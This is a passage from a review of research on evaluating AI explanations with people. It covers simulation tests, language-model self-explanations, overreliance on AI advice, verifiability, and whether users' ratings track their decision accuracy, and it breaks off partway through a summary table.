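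The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both far too high. One apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula made larger errors in estimating its sale price, and people with any version of the model did worse than people with no model.

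Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then ran three more experiments, for a total of 3,800 participants.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimates before meeting the model | No significant difference |
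| 4 | 800 | Some participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third experiment used a measure called weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A score of 1 means that someone adopted the model's prediction, and 0.5 means that they settled halfway between their own estimate and the model's. Scores also did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting mistakes, possibly because they had already looked at each apartment themselves and noticed the odd ones.

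The fourth experiment tested whether people who saw the formula were failing to notice that an apartment was strange. A message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms made people correct the model more. As before, seeing the formula did harm when there was no message, but it did no significant harm when there was one.

The fourth experiment also dealt with a flaw in the first two, where each participant's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they chose their own price. Someone who had correctly guessed an inflated figure could have been drawn towards it, so the prediction task itself could have caused the harm. The fourth experiment had no prediction task, and people who saw the formula still corrected the model less.

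A team that chose a design by its simulation scores would have picked the clear two-feature model. That choice would not have helped users with ordinary apartments, and it would have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes than users of a black box. This is stronger evidence against simulation scores than the nutrition experiment, where the two designs tied on simulation.

The scores did contain some useful information. The clear eight-feature model was the hardest to predict, and its users also made the largest price errors in the first two experiments. Simulation therefore identified the worst design, though not the best. (The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiments, so it deserves less weight than the results they had planned to test.)

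These results generalise only to a limited extent. The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, and the model was simple and made only one kind of mistake. Showing people a model's entire formula is also quite different from showing them a LIME explanation for a single case.

### Explanations that language models write

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, often convincingly. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations let people predict the model's answers to other questions. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say the same about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

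Chen and colleagues measured two properties of an explanation. They had language models write follow-up questions, and then asked people whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. Using only the questions for which it did:

precision = share of questions where the model gave the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

An explanation is more general when it applies to more questions. For instance, "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork". Generality turned out to be unrelated to how well an explanation helps users predict the model's answers.

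On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for explanations from GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for those from GPT-4. It was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after its answer. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, so the test could detect bad explanations. However, nobody first predicted the answers without an explanation, so these figures don't show how much the explanations added. Common sense might have been enough to predict many of the answers.

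Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logical it seemed. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, so more plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions. People did agree to some extent about which explanations were plausible, since their ratings correlated with each other at 0.388.

The true correlation could be somewhat higher than the measured one, because each precision score is based on a handful of yes-or-no questions, which makes it noisy, and because the explanations came from systems with fairly similar average precision. Still, a strong correlation would probably have shown up. Chen and colleagues conclude that training language models to produce explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more helpful for predicting what the models will do.

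Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing round without explanations. Their 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

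Hong and Roth describe the improvement in participants' predictions as a measurable gain, but it was slight. Participants also became much more confident in their predictions, which seems more important. The explanations helped most when they stated a general principle that also covered the new question. Sometimes they made predictions worse. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and assumed from this that the model would call police work dangerous.

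The type of follow-up question also affects the results. Explanations raised accuracy by six points when Hong and Roth added background facts to the original question, but lowered it by two when GPT-3.5 wrote the follow-up. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that results also depend on the task. Explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but left a lot of room for improvement in predicting its medical suggestions.

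Many researchers now use a second language model in place of the human predictor because it is much cheaper. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But in Hong and Roth's study, the language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time. Across the full set of questions, the average gain from explanations was about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, compared with two points for people.

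Results from these automated tests disagree with each other too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped a predictor model anticipate the behaviour of every language model tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two Qwen models with five predictors and found no such benefit. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. The researchers suggest the two studies may disagree because they used different tasks.

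A team that relied on an automated test could therefore conclude that an explanation is very helpful when it barely helps people. Even the tests with people measured only how well they could predict the model. Chen and colleagues leave to future work whether better predictions lead to better debugging or teaching.

### Quizzes about the model

Some newer systems let people ask a chatbot about a model and its predictions, and researchers often test them with a quiz. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace the part of an existing chatbot, TalkToModel, that interprets questions and writes replies. Both versions used the same explanations of the same model, which predicts whether a patient has diabetes.

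Thirty laypeople used each version to answer nine multiple-choice questions. Excluding questions they said they couldn't answer, they got 92.1% right with the new version and 59.0% with the original. Counting those questions as wrong, the scores were 84.1% and 53.3%. Participants also needed about half as many messages per correct answer with the new version, and 80% preferred it.

The questions covered, for example, the number of features in the dataset, the model's prediction for a particular patient and the feature that mattered most to that prediction. One type asked what the model would predict if a value such as glucose were higher or lower. Participants could get the answer by typing the question into the chat, so they didn't have to predict the model's behavior themselves, as they would in counterfactual simulation. Hase and Bansal had kept explanations separate from test inputs so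 that the explanations wouldn't give away the answers, whereas the researchers in this study designed the questions so that the chatbot could answer them.

The study is good evidence that the new chatbot is easier to get information from, which was largely what Nguyen and colleagues set out to test. Their claim that such systems help users understand how AI models behave goes further than this evidence, because a participant could have scored 100% by copying answers from the chat. Participants didn't have to predict the model unaided or judge whether a patient really had diabetes.

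Ease of access may also depend on what else is available. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chatbot with a conventional dashboard, both using the same heart-disease model and explanation methods. The five participants, all with healthcare backgrounds, saw strengths in each, and the three who gave interviews wanted a combination. Five people are too few to show which one leads to better answers, let alone better decisions.

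### Can decisions improve without better predictions?

Supporters of simulation tests can accept most of this criticism and still defend the tests. Hase and Bansal value simulation because someone who can predict a model's outputs on new inputs has some grasp of why it produces them. Chen and colleagues add that people with an accurate picture of a model know what it can and can't do, which should stop them from trusting it too much. On this view, an explanation that fails the test can be ruled out, though passing doesn't guarantee better decisions.

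That defence works only if people need to get better at predicting the model to make better decisions. The apartment experiments suggest that they don't. People with a black-box model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than people with no model, even though they were poor at guessing its predictions. This doesn't refute the defence by itself, because the defence is about what explanations add to a model's advice, and good advice can help people who don't know where it comes from.

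The warning about unusual apartments is a better test. It described the apartment and gave no information about how the model worked, but it helped people correct the model's mistakes, including people who could not see the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not measure how well people predicted the model in that experiment, so the warning might have improved their predictions too. But because it described only the apartment, better predictions are probably not why it helped people correct mistakes.

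The evidence hardest to reconcile with the defence comes from the invented apartment with three bathrooms, where worse predictions of the model went with better decisions. People who were shown a black-box model seem to have assumed that it would adjust for how unusual the apartment was, so their guesses of its prediction were too low. But their own price estimates were better than those of people who could see the formula.

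People therefore don't need to be able to predict a model to make better decisions with it, and a team that rejects explanations for failing a prediction test could discard useful ones. It is still reasonable to require success on such a test before claiming that people understand a model. That understanding has other uses. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found apartments that their model would misprice by reading its formula and noticing how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price.

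## Why deciding differs from predicting the model

Participants in a forward simulation test have to work out the model's output, but in a decision task they can see it. This difference is one reason why people who predict a model well may not make good decisions with it. Another is that a prediction test pushes people to study the explanation, whereas someone who already has the model's advice can accept it without reading further.

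### The answer is already on the screen

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. Ana can predict all of its answers but can't tell which are wrong, so she accepts all of them and scores 75%. Ben can't predict the AI at all, but he knows enough about the subject to reverse half of its 25 wrong answers while keeping all 75 correct ones, so he scores 87.5%. A simulation test would rank Ana far above Ben.

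To put this generally, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of wrong advice that a person catches, and *f* the share of correct advice that they reject by mistake. For a yes-or-no question:

gain over always following the AI = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

Skill at predicting the AI does not appear in the formula, so it can improve decisions only by raising *c* or lowering *f*. False alarms do a lot of harm when the AI is usually right. Ben would lose his whole advantage if he also rejected one in six of the correct answers.

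Being able to predict a model can help a person catch its errors if they also know something about the task. In the apartment experiments, someone who had read the model's formula could predict that it would add a large fixed amount for every bathroom. To see that the resulting price was wrong, they also had to know that buyers wouldn't pay that much for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. Someone who knew this could have rejected the price without the formula, because the inflated price was on the screen.

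This explains the results on ordinary apartments. People who saw the clear two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, but everyone with a model was shown the prediction before settling on a price, so the better guessers had only worked out a number that the others were given anyway.

### Do people use the explanation?

Buçinca and colleagues proposed that preferences reversed between their two nutrition experiments because people avoid mental effort where they can. Participants who predicted the AI's answers had to work through the explanations, so they preferred the examples, which took less thought. Participants who made decisions could skip the ingredient lists and accept the advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that these participants may even have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI. However, participants in the prediction experiment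 reported only slightly more mental effort for ingredients than for examples (2.94 versus 2.79 out of 5).

*To Trust or to Think* tested what happens when people can't easily accept advice. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove from a meal, they followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% among people who saw the advice and explanation immediately. They also found the right ingredient more often in these cases (27% against 8%). But their accuracy across all meals was almost the same (57% against 56%), which implies they did roughly five points worse when the AI was right.

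One detail fits the effort account badly. People who enjoy demanding thinking should be less likely to skip explanations. Yet when they saw the advice immediately, they followed 77% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 50% among people who enjoy such thinking less. (The second group mostly replaced the AI's mistakes with their own, and both groups found the right ingredient less than 10% of the time.)

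What people fail to learn is better evidence that they skip explanations. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Participants answered three questions related to each nutrition fact: one without help, one with some form of help, and a final one that tested whether they had learned the fact. Gajos and Mamykina scored learning as roughly the share of the possible improvement that participants achieved.

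| Help with the middle question | Learning score | Learning score with no help and only "correct" or "not quite" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and explanation together | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Each row is a separate experiment with over 200 people, and only the last difference was statistically significant. Gajos and Mamykina replicated it with new participants. All three kinds of help improved people's answers to the middle question. But people learned from an explanation such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat" only when the AI's answer was missing and they had to work it out from the explanation. A prediction test also withholds the AI's answer, so this resembles the difference between deciding and predicting.

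The evidence is still indirect. Gajos and Mamykina measured learning, not attention, and people may read a sentence without remembering it. Green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone but to the recommended answer in the other designs, which may have affected what people read. The AI was always correct, so the experiments can't show whether closer reading helps people reject wrong advice.

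Answering first produced no detectable learning here (middle row), although the same design reduced overreliance in *To Trust or to Think*. This is some evidence against the idea that answering first makes people study the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who answer first may reflect more on what they already know and stick to their own judgement, without combining it with the AI's information.

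*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tried to measure attention more directly by hiding a test inside an AI explanation. 87% of the participants shown the test failed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well. The test also appeared only when the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, so these participants had little reason to read on. People might read more carefully when the AI disagrees with them.

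### Looking at the explanation instead of the evidence

People skipping explanations can't account for all the harm that explanations do. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its inflated prices than people who didn't see it. The formula couldn't have had this effect if the people who saw it had ignored it.

Eye-tracking studies suggest that explanations may make people search less, even when they need to search. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) compared an AI that highlighted suspected faults in moulds with one that gave no such explanation. When the AI highlighted a real fault, people looked at it in 94% of cases, compared with 75% without highlights. But when the highlight was in the wrong place, they spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds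 without highlights.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar shift among 16 participants per design. With explanations, participants gave a larger share of their attention to the AI's advice and a smaller share to the shift plan, where they could have checked the advice. The absolute time they spent on each part of the screen did not reliably change. The researchers think the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, but people may also have checked less than they needed to.

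The same mechanism may explain why a warning about unusual apartments helped people correct the model. The warning may have drawn their attention back to the apartment, but this is a guess because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not track eye movements.

### Making mistakes cheaper to check

If people skip explanations because checking is too much work, making checking easier or more rewarding should reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022).

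Participants looked at a maze and decided which of four exits a path from the start would reach. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was the route it had taken to that exit, either highlighted on the maze or written as directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the AI was wrong, the route always went through a wall.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer. Their mazes had 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). A highlighted route saves little work in a small maze, which is easy to solve without it. It saves more in a large maze, which takes a long time to solve, because the route is still quick to follow.

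| Study | New participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Advice with a highlighted route and advice alone | The route reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear difference in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 170 | A highlighted route and written directions | Less overreliance with the highlighted route in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 31 | Routes that stopped at the wall, or turned blue after crossing it, and the earlier designs | No overreliance at all with the blue section |
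| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 50 cents and of 1 cent for each correct hard maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | More for medium mazes than easy ones, and more for highlighted routes than written directions |

Studies 2 and 3 reused data from earlier participants. Written directions did no better than advice alone, even though they described the same route as the highlights. People therefore had the information they needed to catch a mistake but didn't use it, as the effort account predicts.

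The evidence that explanations help more in harder mazes is weaker than it seems. The researchers estimated that explanations reduced overreliance by 1.74 in hard mazes and 0.16 in easy ones, on the scale of their statistical model. But the 95% interval for easy mazes, −1.68 to 2.17, includes the estimate for hard mazes, so explanations could have helped as much in easy mazes as in hard ones.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected overreliance to fall in medium mazes, but they found no clear reduction. There was probably little overreliance to remove in the easy mazes, because the researchers kept only those that all six pilot participants had solved.

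The mazes also don't separate the effect of effort from the effect of information. Only wrong routes crossed a wall, so whenever the AI was wrong, its explanation contained proof of the mistake. The blue section appeared only when the AI was wrong, so its presence alone was enough to signal a mistake. Fifteen people saw it, so the figure of zero overreliance is based on few decisions. The bonus is better evidence for the effect of effort, because it changed what people could gain without changing the information they had. But it may have led them to solve more mazes themselves instead of studying the AI's routes.

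### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. Showing a route through a maze, for example, lets a person check the AI's solution, because following a route is much easier than finding one. The paper compares this to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

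The format of an explanation doesn't determine whether a reader can use it to check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld give two examples that use highlighted text. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can confirm the answer. In the other, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlight may accurately show what drove the output, but the reader has to read the whole review to find the mistake.

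On this view, faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A person can use a valid proof even if the AI reached its answer some other way, while an exact list of a large model's weights is faithful but impractical to check.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and in all five they record complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. They record none in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, people and the AI achieved complementary performance with the explanation, but also with only the AI's advice and confidence scores.

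This pattern is less decisive than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were available. They also acknowledge that explanations can sometimes help by exposing an obvious flaw, and they cite a study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, not included in the table, in which people shown similar cases did better than either people or the AI alone.

The argument also risks being circular, because "explanations help when people can use them to tell whether the answer is right" is close to a definition of helping. Researchers can test it by using it to predict results in advance. Fok and Weld make some predictions about mazes, which they did not test. Highlighting 90% of a route should still help. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, showing the route to one exit should not produce complementary performance, but showing the shortest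 route to each exit should.

Even a checkable explanation has limits. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the person knows that the route is invalid, but not whether the exit is reachable, and still has to find the right answer. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, so someone who rejects its explanation may reject a correct answer. Some outcomes also depend partly on chance, so no explanation lets a loan officer verify today that a borrower will repay in three years.

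### When a prediction test should work

The maze explanations show how a simulation test could miss both problems. Imagine that participants see the AI's route but not its chosen exit, and have to predict the exit. Anyone can follow a highlighted route to its end, so the plain route and the one with a blue section should both score close to 100%. The test would miss the advantage of the blue section because it asks where the route ends, not whether the route is valid. Written directions might score nearly as well, because participants would have to trace them to answer. In real decisions, people could leave them unread. (Vasconcelos and colleagues did not run such a test.)

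If information is the main problem, simulation should be a better guide to decisions when the same details reveal both the AI's output and its mistakes. The nutrition experiments offer a partial test, because the explanations often showed that the AI had misread the food. Simulation scores on the AI's mistakes were almost identical for the two designs, but decisions differed. Someone who notices that the AI has mistaken churros for fries may doubt its advice without being able to work out whether its fat estimate is above or below the cutoff.

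If effort is the main problem, simulation should be a better guide when mistakes have serious consequences or checking is easy, because people would then study the explanation. The maze studies support part of this, since larger bonuses and clearer routes reduced overreliance. A full test would measure both simulation and decisions at several levels of reward and see whether the two rankings of explanations become more similar as the reward increases. None of the experiments described here did that. The think-aloud study loosely fits the prediction, since people who voiced their thoughts while deciding had preferences like those of people who predicted the AI.

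*To Trust or to Think* predicts that people will perform better on proxy tasks than on real decisions because proxy tasks force them to pay attention. The earlier nutrition experiments didn't show this pattern. Participants predicted the AI correctly 64% of the time, but made correct decisions 74% of the time when given advice and explanations. The scores measure different things, and the people making decisions could see the AI's answer, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of attention. But it shows that a proxy score can be lower than decision accuracy, so a team can't correct for the difference just by lowering proxy scores.

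## What users' ratings do and do not track

Asking people to rate an explanation is even easier than asking them to predict a model's output. How useful the ratings are depends on what a team wants to learn, and researchers often combine three questions that can have different answers.

Suppose a company has two designs for explaining its verdicts on used cars, and each buyer sees and rates one of them. The first question, about designs, is whether the one with the higher average rating also leads to more correct decisions. The second, about users, is whether buyers who give a design higher ratings decide better than buyers who give the same design lower ratings. The third, about cases, is whether a buyer who rates the explanation for every car decides better on the cars whose explanations they rated higher.

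A company that is choosing a design needs the answer about designs. The answer about users would help it find customers who are struggling, and the answer about cases would help it find individual explanations that mislead people. Mathematically, the overall relationship is the sum of three parts:

covariance of ratings and accuracy = part between designs + part between users of the same design + part between cases for the same user

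The parts can have different signs, so a pooled correlation is no more useful for choosing a design here than in the invented example with forward simulation scores.

### Choosing a design by its ratings

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people would rate explanations lower if they contained no information. Players recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk practised chess puzzles that used two tactics, the fork and the pin. After a wrong move, an AI assistant recommended the right one. One group got no explanation for the recommendation. A second got a "placebic" explanation, which sounds like a reason but adds nothing, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third got an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then tried five more puzzles without help.

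Players who had seen actionable explanations scored significantly higher on these test puzzles than players who had seen placebic ones, but not significantly higher than players who had seen none. The groups' survey answers did not differ significantly on satisfaction or on how much the explanations had helped.

Shymanski and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that empty and useful explanations would satisfy people equally. But only about 30 people per group answered the survey, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. The performance result also has a weakness, because the researchers discarded 44% of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes, though they removed almost the same share from each group.

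For a companion paper, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same three researchers ran an experiment separate from the chess study. They recruited 189 new participants on a different website, Prolific, and asked them to choose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming a US Social Security pension. An actionable explanation might be that someone with a long life ahead should claim later because the monthly payments will be higher, while a placebic one might be only that claiming at 70 pays the most.

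| Result on the final test | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: average score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pensions: average error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Actionable explanations again beat placebic ones, and again none of the ratings differed significantly. This time the researchers also tested whether the ratings were close enough to count as equal. Satisfaction with the AI assistant was equal to within half a point on a seven-point scale, which is much better evidence that the two groups were similarly satisfied than a non-significant difference.

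The other two ratings favoured the actionable explanations, by 0.23 and 0.30 standard deviations. The corresponding gap in test error was about 0.60 (calculated from the published averages). With 63 people per group, the study was too small to detect a difference of 0.30 reliably, which would take about 175 per group. The ratings may therefore have contained a weak signal in favour of the better design that a team with an ordinary sample would have missed.

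Both experiments tested learning by measuring what people could do alone once they no longer had the explanations. The results may not apply to decisions people make while seeing the AI's advice.

For the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of responses from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. They use "explanation" to mean details that support the answer, which may have nothing to do with how the model produced it.

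| Added to the answer | Confidence and ratings | Reliance on correct answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher | Higher, but by less | Lower |

The table shows people's ratings of how well the response justified its answer and how far they could act on it. Explanations and sources both raised these ratings, but they had opposite effects on how often people accepted a wrong answer. A team that relied on the ratings would have approved both features without learning that one of them increased overreliance.

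Participants did notice some bad explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory, and participants relied less on those three answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three methods of drawing saliency maps (LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation) in a study with 166 people. They evaluated the methods with ratings, with behavioural tasks that tested how well people understood the model, and with computed scores. Which method came out best depended on the kind of measure. Because the tasks were proxy tasks, the study shows a mismatch between ratings and understanding, but not which method would have led to better decisions.

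Zhong and Negre (2024) found similar results for film recommendations, with more designs. In *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, they collected 147 responses to a system with six styles of explanation. People rated a recommended film from the explanation alone, then again after reading the film's details. If the two ratings matched, the explanation had given an accurate impression.

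Participants thought the most effective style of explanation was to describe a film as similar to others they had watched, but this style had the second-largest measured gap of the six. Perceived effectiveness and the measured gaps ranked only six of the 15 possible pairs of styles in the same order, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

The measured gaps did not differ significantly, so their order may be mostly noise. They are also averages of positive and negative numbers, so a style that made half its users much too optimistic and the other half much too pessimistic could have an average gap of zero.

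### A case where the ratings were right

Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, found that explanations people rated as more helpful also worked better. Fifty people wrote 1,200 messages to guide a partner through 24 maps of a grid-like dungeon with hidden treasure. The writers could see the whole map, while the partner could see only the nearby squares.

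The researchers then used software to rank the messages. A language model turned each message into a plan, a simulated player followed the plan, and the message scored well if the player reached the treasure reliably, by a short route, and without having to reinterpret the instructions. For each map, they used this ranking to pick a good, a medium and a bad message. A second group of 50 people rated how helpful the messages were, and 150 others used them to find the treasure.

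Helpfulness ratings and route lengths both followed the software's ranking. From each level to the next, ratings rose by about 18 points and routes became 3.65 steps shorter. Routes were 7.73 steps shorter on average with a message than without one.

Directions were associated with both higher ratings and fewer steps. Messages that only gave directions had an average rating of 62, compared with 25 for messages that only said roughly where the treasure was. Players whose messages included directions took about 25 steps, compared with 34 for players whose messages didn't.

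This is good evidence that ratings can identify the better of two explanations when the difference is large. But the software had selected the three messages for each map to be far apart in quality, and two candidates for a product would probably be closer. Even so, the gains in route length varied more between maps than expected from the ratings. And since the raters and the players were different people, the experiment can't show whether individuals who rate a message highly do better with it.

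People also wrote the messages, and no AI made recommendations. A bad message could waste a player's time, but it could not lead the player to accept an AI mistake they would otherwise have rejected, which is how explanations in decision support do much of their harm.

### Do people who give higher ratings perform better?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same data to answer the questions about designs and users, and get different answers. They asked how accurate an explanation has to be before it helps people predict an AI. Studies like the one by Kares and colleagues can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because real saliency methods also produce maps that differ in appearance and complexity. Baer and colleagues therefore simulated both the AI and its explanations.

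Participants saw a jagged line on a chart and predicted whether the AI would label it Class A or Class B. The AI's label depended on one short stretch of the line, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. A heatmap showed participants where to look. In one group it covered exactly the right stretch, and in the other three the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped. The 200 participants, about 50 per group, made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it.

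| Correctness of the explanation | Average prediction accuracy | Standard deviation | Correlation of ratings with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | .28 to .43 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | Near zero for most items |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | Near zero |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | Near zero for most items |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

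Many people performed near chance even with perfect explanations. Of the 23 participants in the top group who got at least 80% right, only 12 could name the rule the AI used. Someone who predicts well but cannot say why might honestly rate their own understanding as low.

The ratings ranked the designs reasonably well but were much worse at measuring how much people understood. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, which is the same order as the accuracy scores. But the 37% said they understood an AI that their group could predict barely better than chance.

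Participants rated five statements about the explanations, covering things like detail, completeness and helpfulness. Averaged across the four groups, the ratings correlated with each other at .65 to .83, so they seem to have measured one general opinion more than five separate qualities. None of them correlated with prediction accuracy at more than .24. (Zhong and Negre found the same kind of overlap for one of their film explanations, where trust and satisfaction correlated at .82.)

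Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings are informative about users only when the explanations are fully correct. They label this analysis exploratory, and chance could explain part of the pattern. If every participant had guessed on all 20 test questions, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were barely higher in the groups whose explanations were 70% and 55% correct. Most of the variation between participants in those groups was therefore luck, which no rating could have tracked.

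The group at 85% is harder to explain this way because its scores varied much more than chance would produce, yet most of its correlations were also near zero. But with 51 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.28 to .28. The difference between the top two groups could easily be due to chance.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, also found almost no relationship between what users reported and how well they did, this time on real decisions as well as predictions. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had diabetes and chose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, with advice from an AI. Some saw rules explaining the advice, some saw examples of similar past situations, and some saw no explanation. There were two experiments with 45 people each.

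In the first experiment, participants predicted the AI's advice in new situations and named the factor that had decided it. People who had seen rules named the right factor more often than the other two groups, but they weren't significantly better at predicting the advice. They also rated their own understanding higher than people without explanations did. So the higher ratings matched how well people identified the deciding factor, but not how well they predicted the advice.

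Across individuals, self-rated understanding had a correlation of −.007 with predicting the advice and .192 with naming the factor. Neither was significant.

In the second experiment, participants made the decisions themselves, with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. Afterwards they rated how well they could tell when the advice was correct. The correlation between this rating and the number of correct decisions they made was .146, with a 95% interval of roughly −.16 to .43. This interval excludes a strong relationship but not a moderately useful one.

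In the pension experiment, by contrast, participants who felt that the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −.39), as did those who thought the explanations had helped them (−.32). These figures pool all the participants, but differences between the designs can explain very little of them. The designs accounted for 6% of the variation in test error and 2% of the variation in satisfaction with the practice, so they could have contributed at most about .035 to the correlation of .39.

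Its third rating, satisfaction with the AI assistant, had a correlation of only −.07 with error. This may be due to the wording, since that rating came from statements about enjoying the assistant and being satisfied with it, while the other two were about being ready for the test and understanding the scenarios.

### Ratings of single explanations

There is much less evidence on whether ratings track accuracy from case to case. The closest comes from Hase and Bansal, because their participants rated each explanation separately. Those ratings did not reliably predict who would answer correctly.

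Even honest ratings may not reveal when an explanation has misled someone. People who accept wrong advice usually do so because it looks right, and an explanation that makes advice look right is likely to get a good rating. The rating and the decision come from the same impression, so when that impression is mistaken, both are wrong. A low rating is more informative because it may mean that the person has noticed a flaw. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people relied less on the self-contradicting explanations.

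Case-by-case ratings matter a great deal for language models because developers train many of these models on people's preferences between answers. Kim and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, and that this preference probably shapes how the models write. If people also prefer explanations that make wrong answers convincing, this training could increase overreliance while ratings improve.

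### What separates the successes from the failures

The studies differ in tasks, participants and questionnaires, so any explanation of the pattern is partly a guess. Whether users could see how well the task had gone seems to explain it best.

| Study | Did ratings favour the better design? | Did users with higher ratings do better? | Could raters check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Different people rated and played | Yes, they had the full map |
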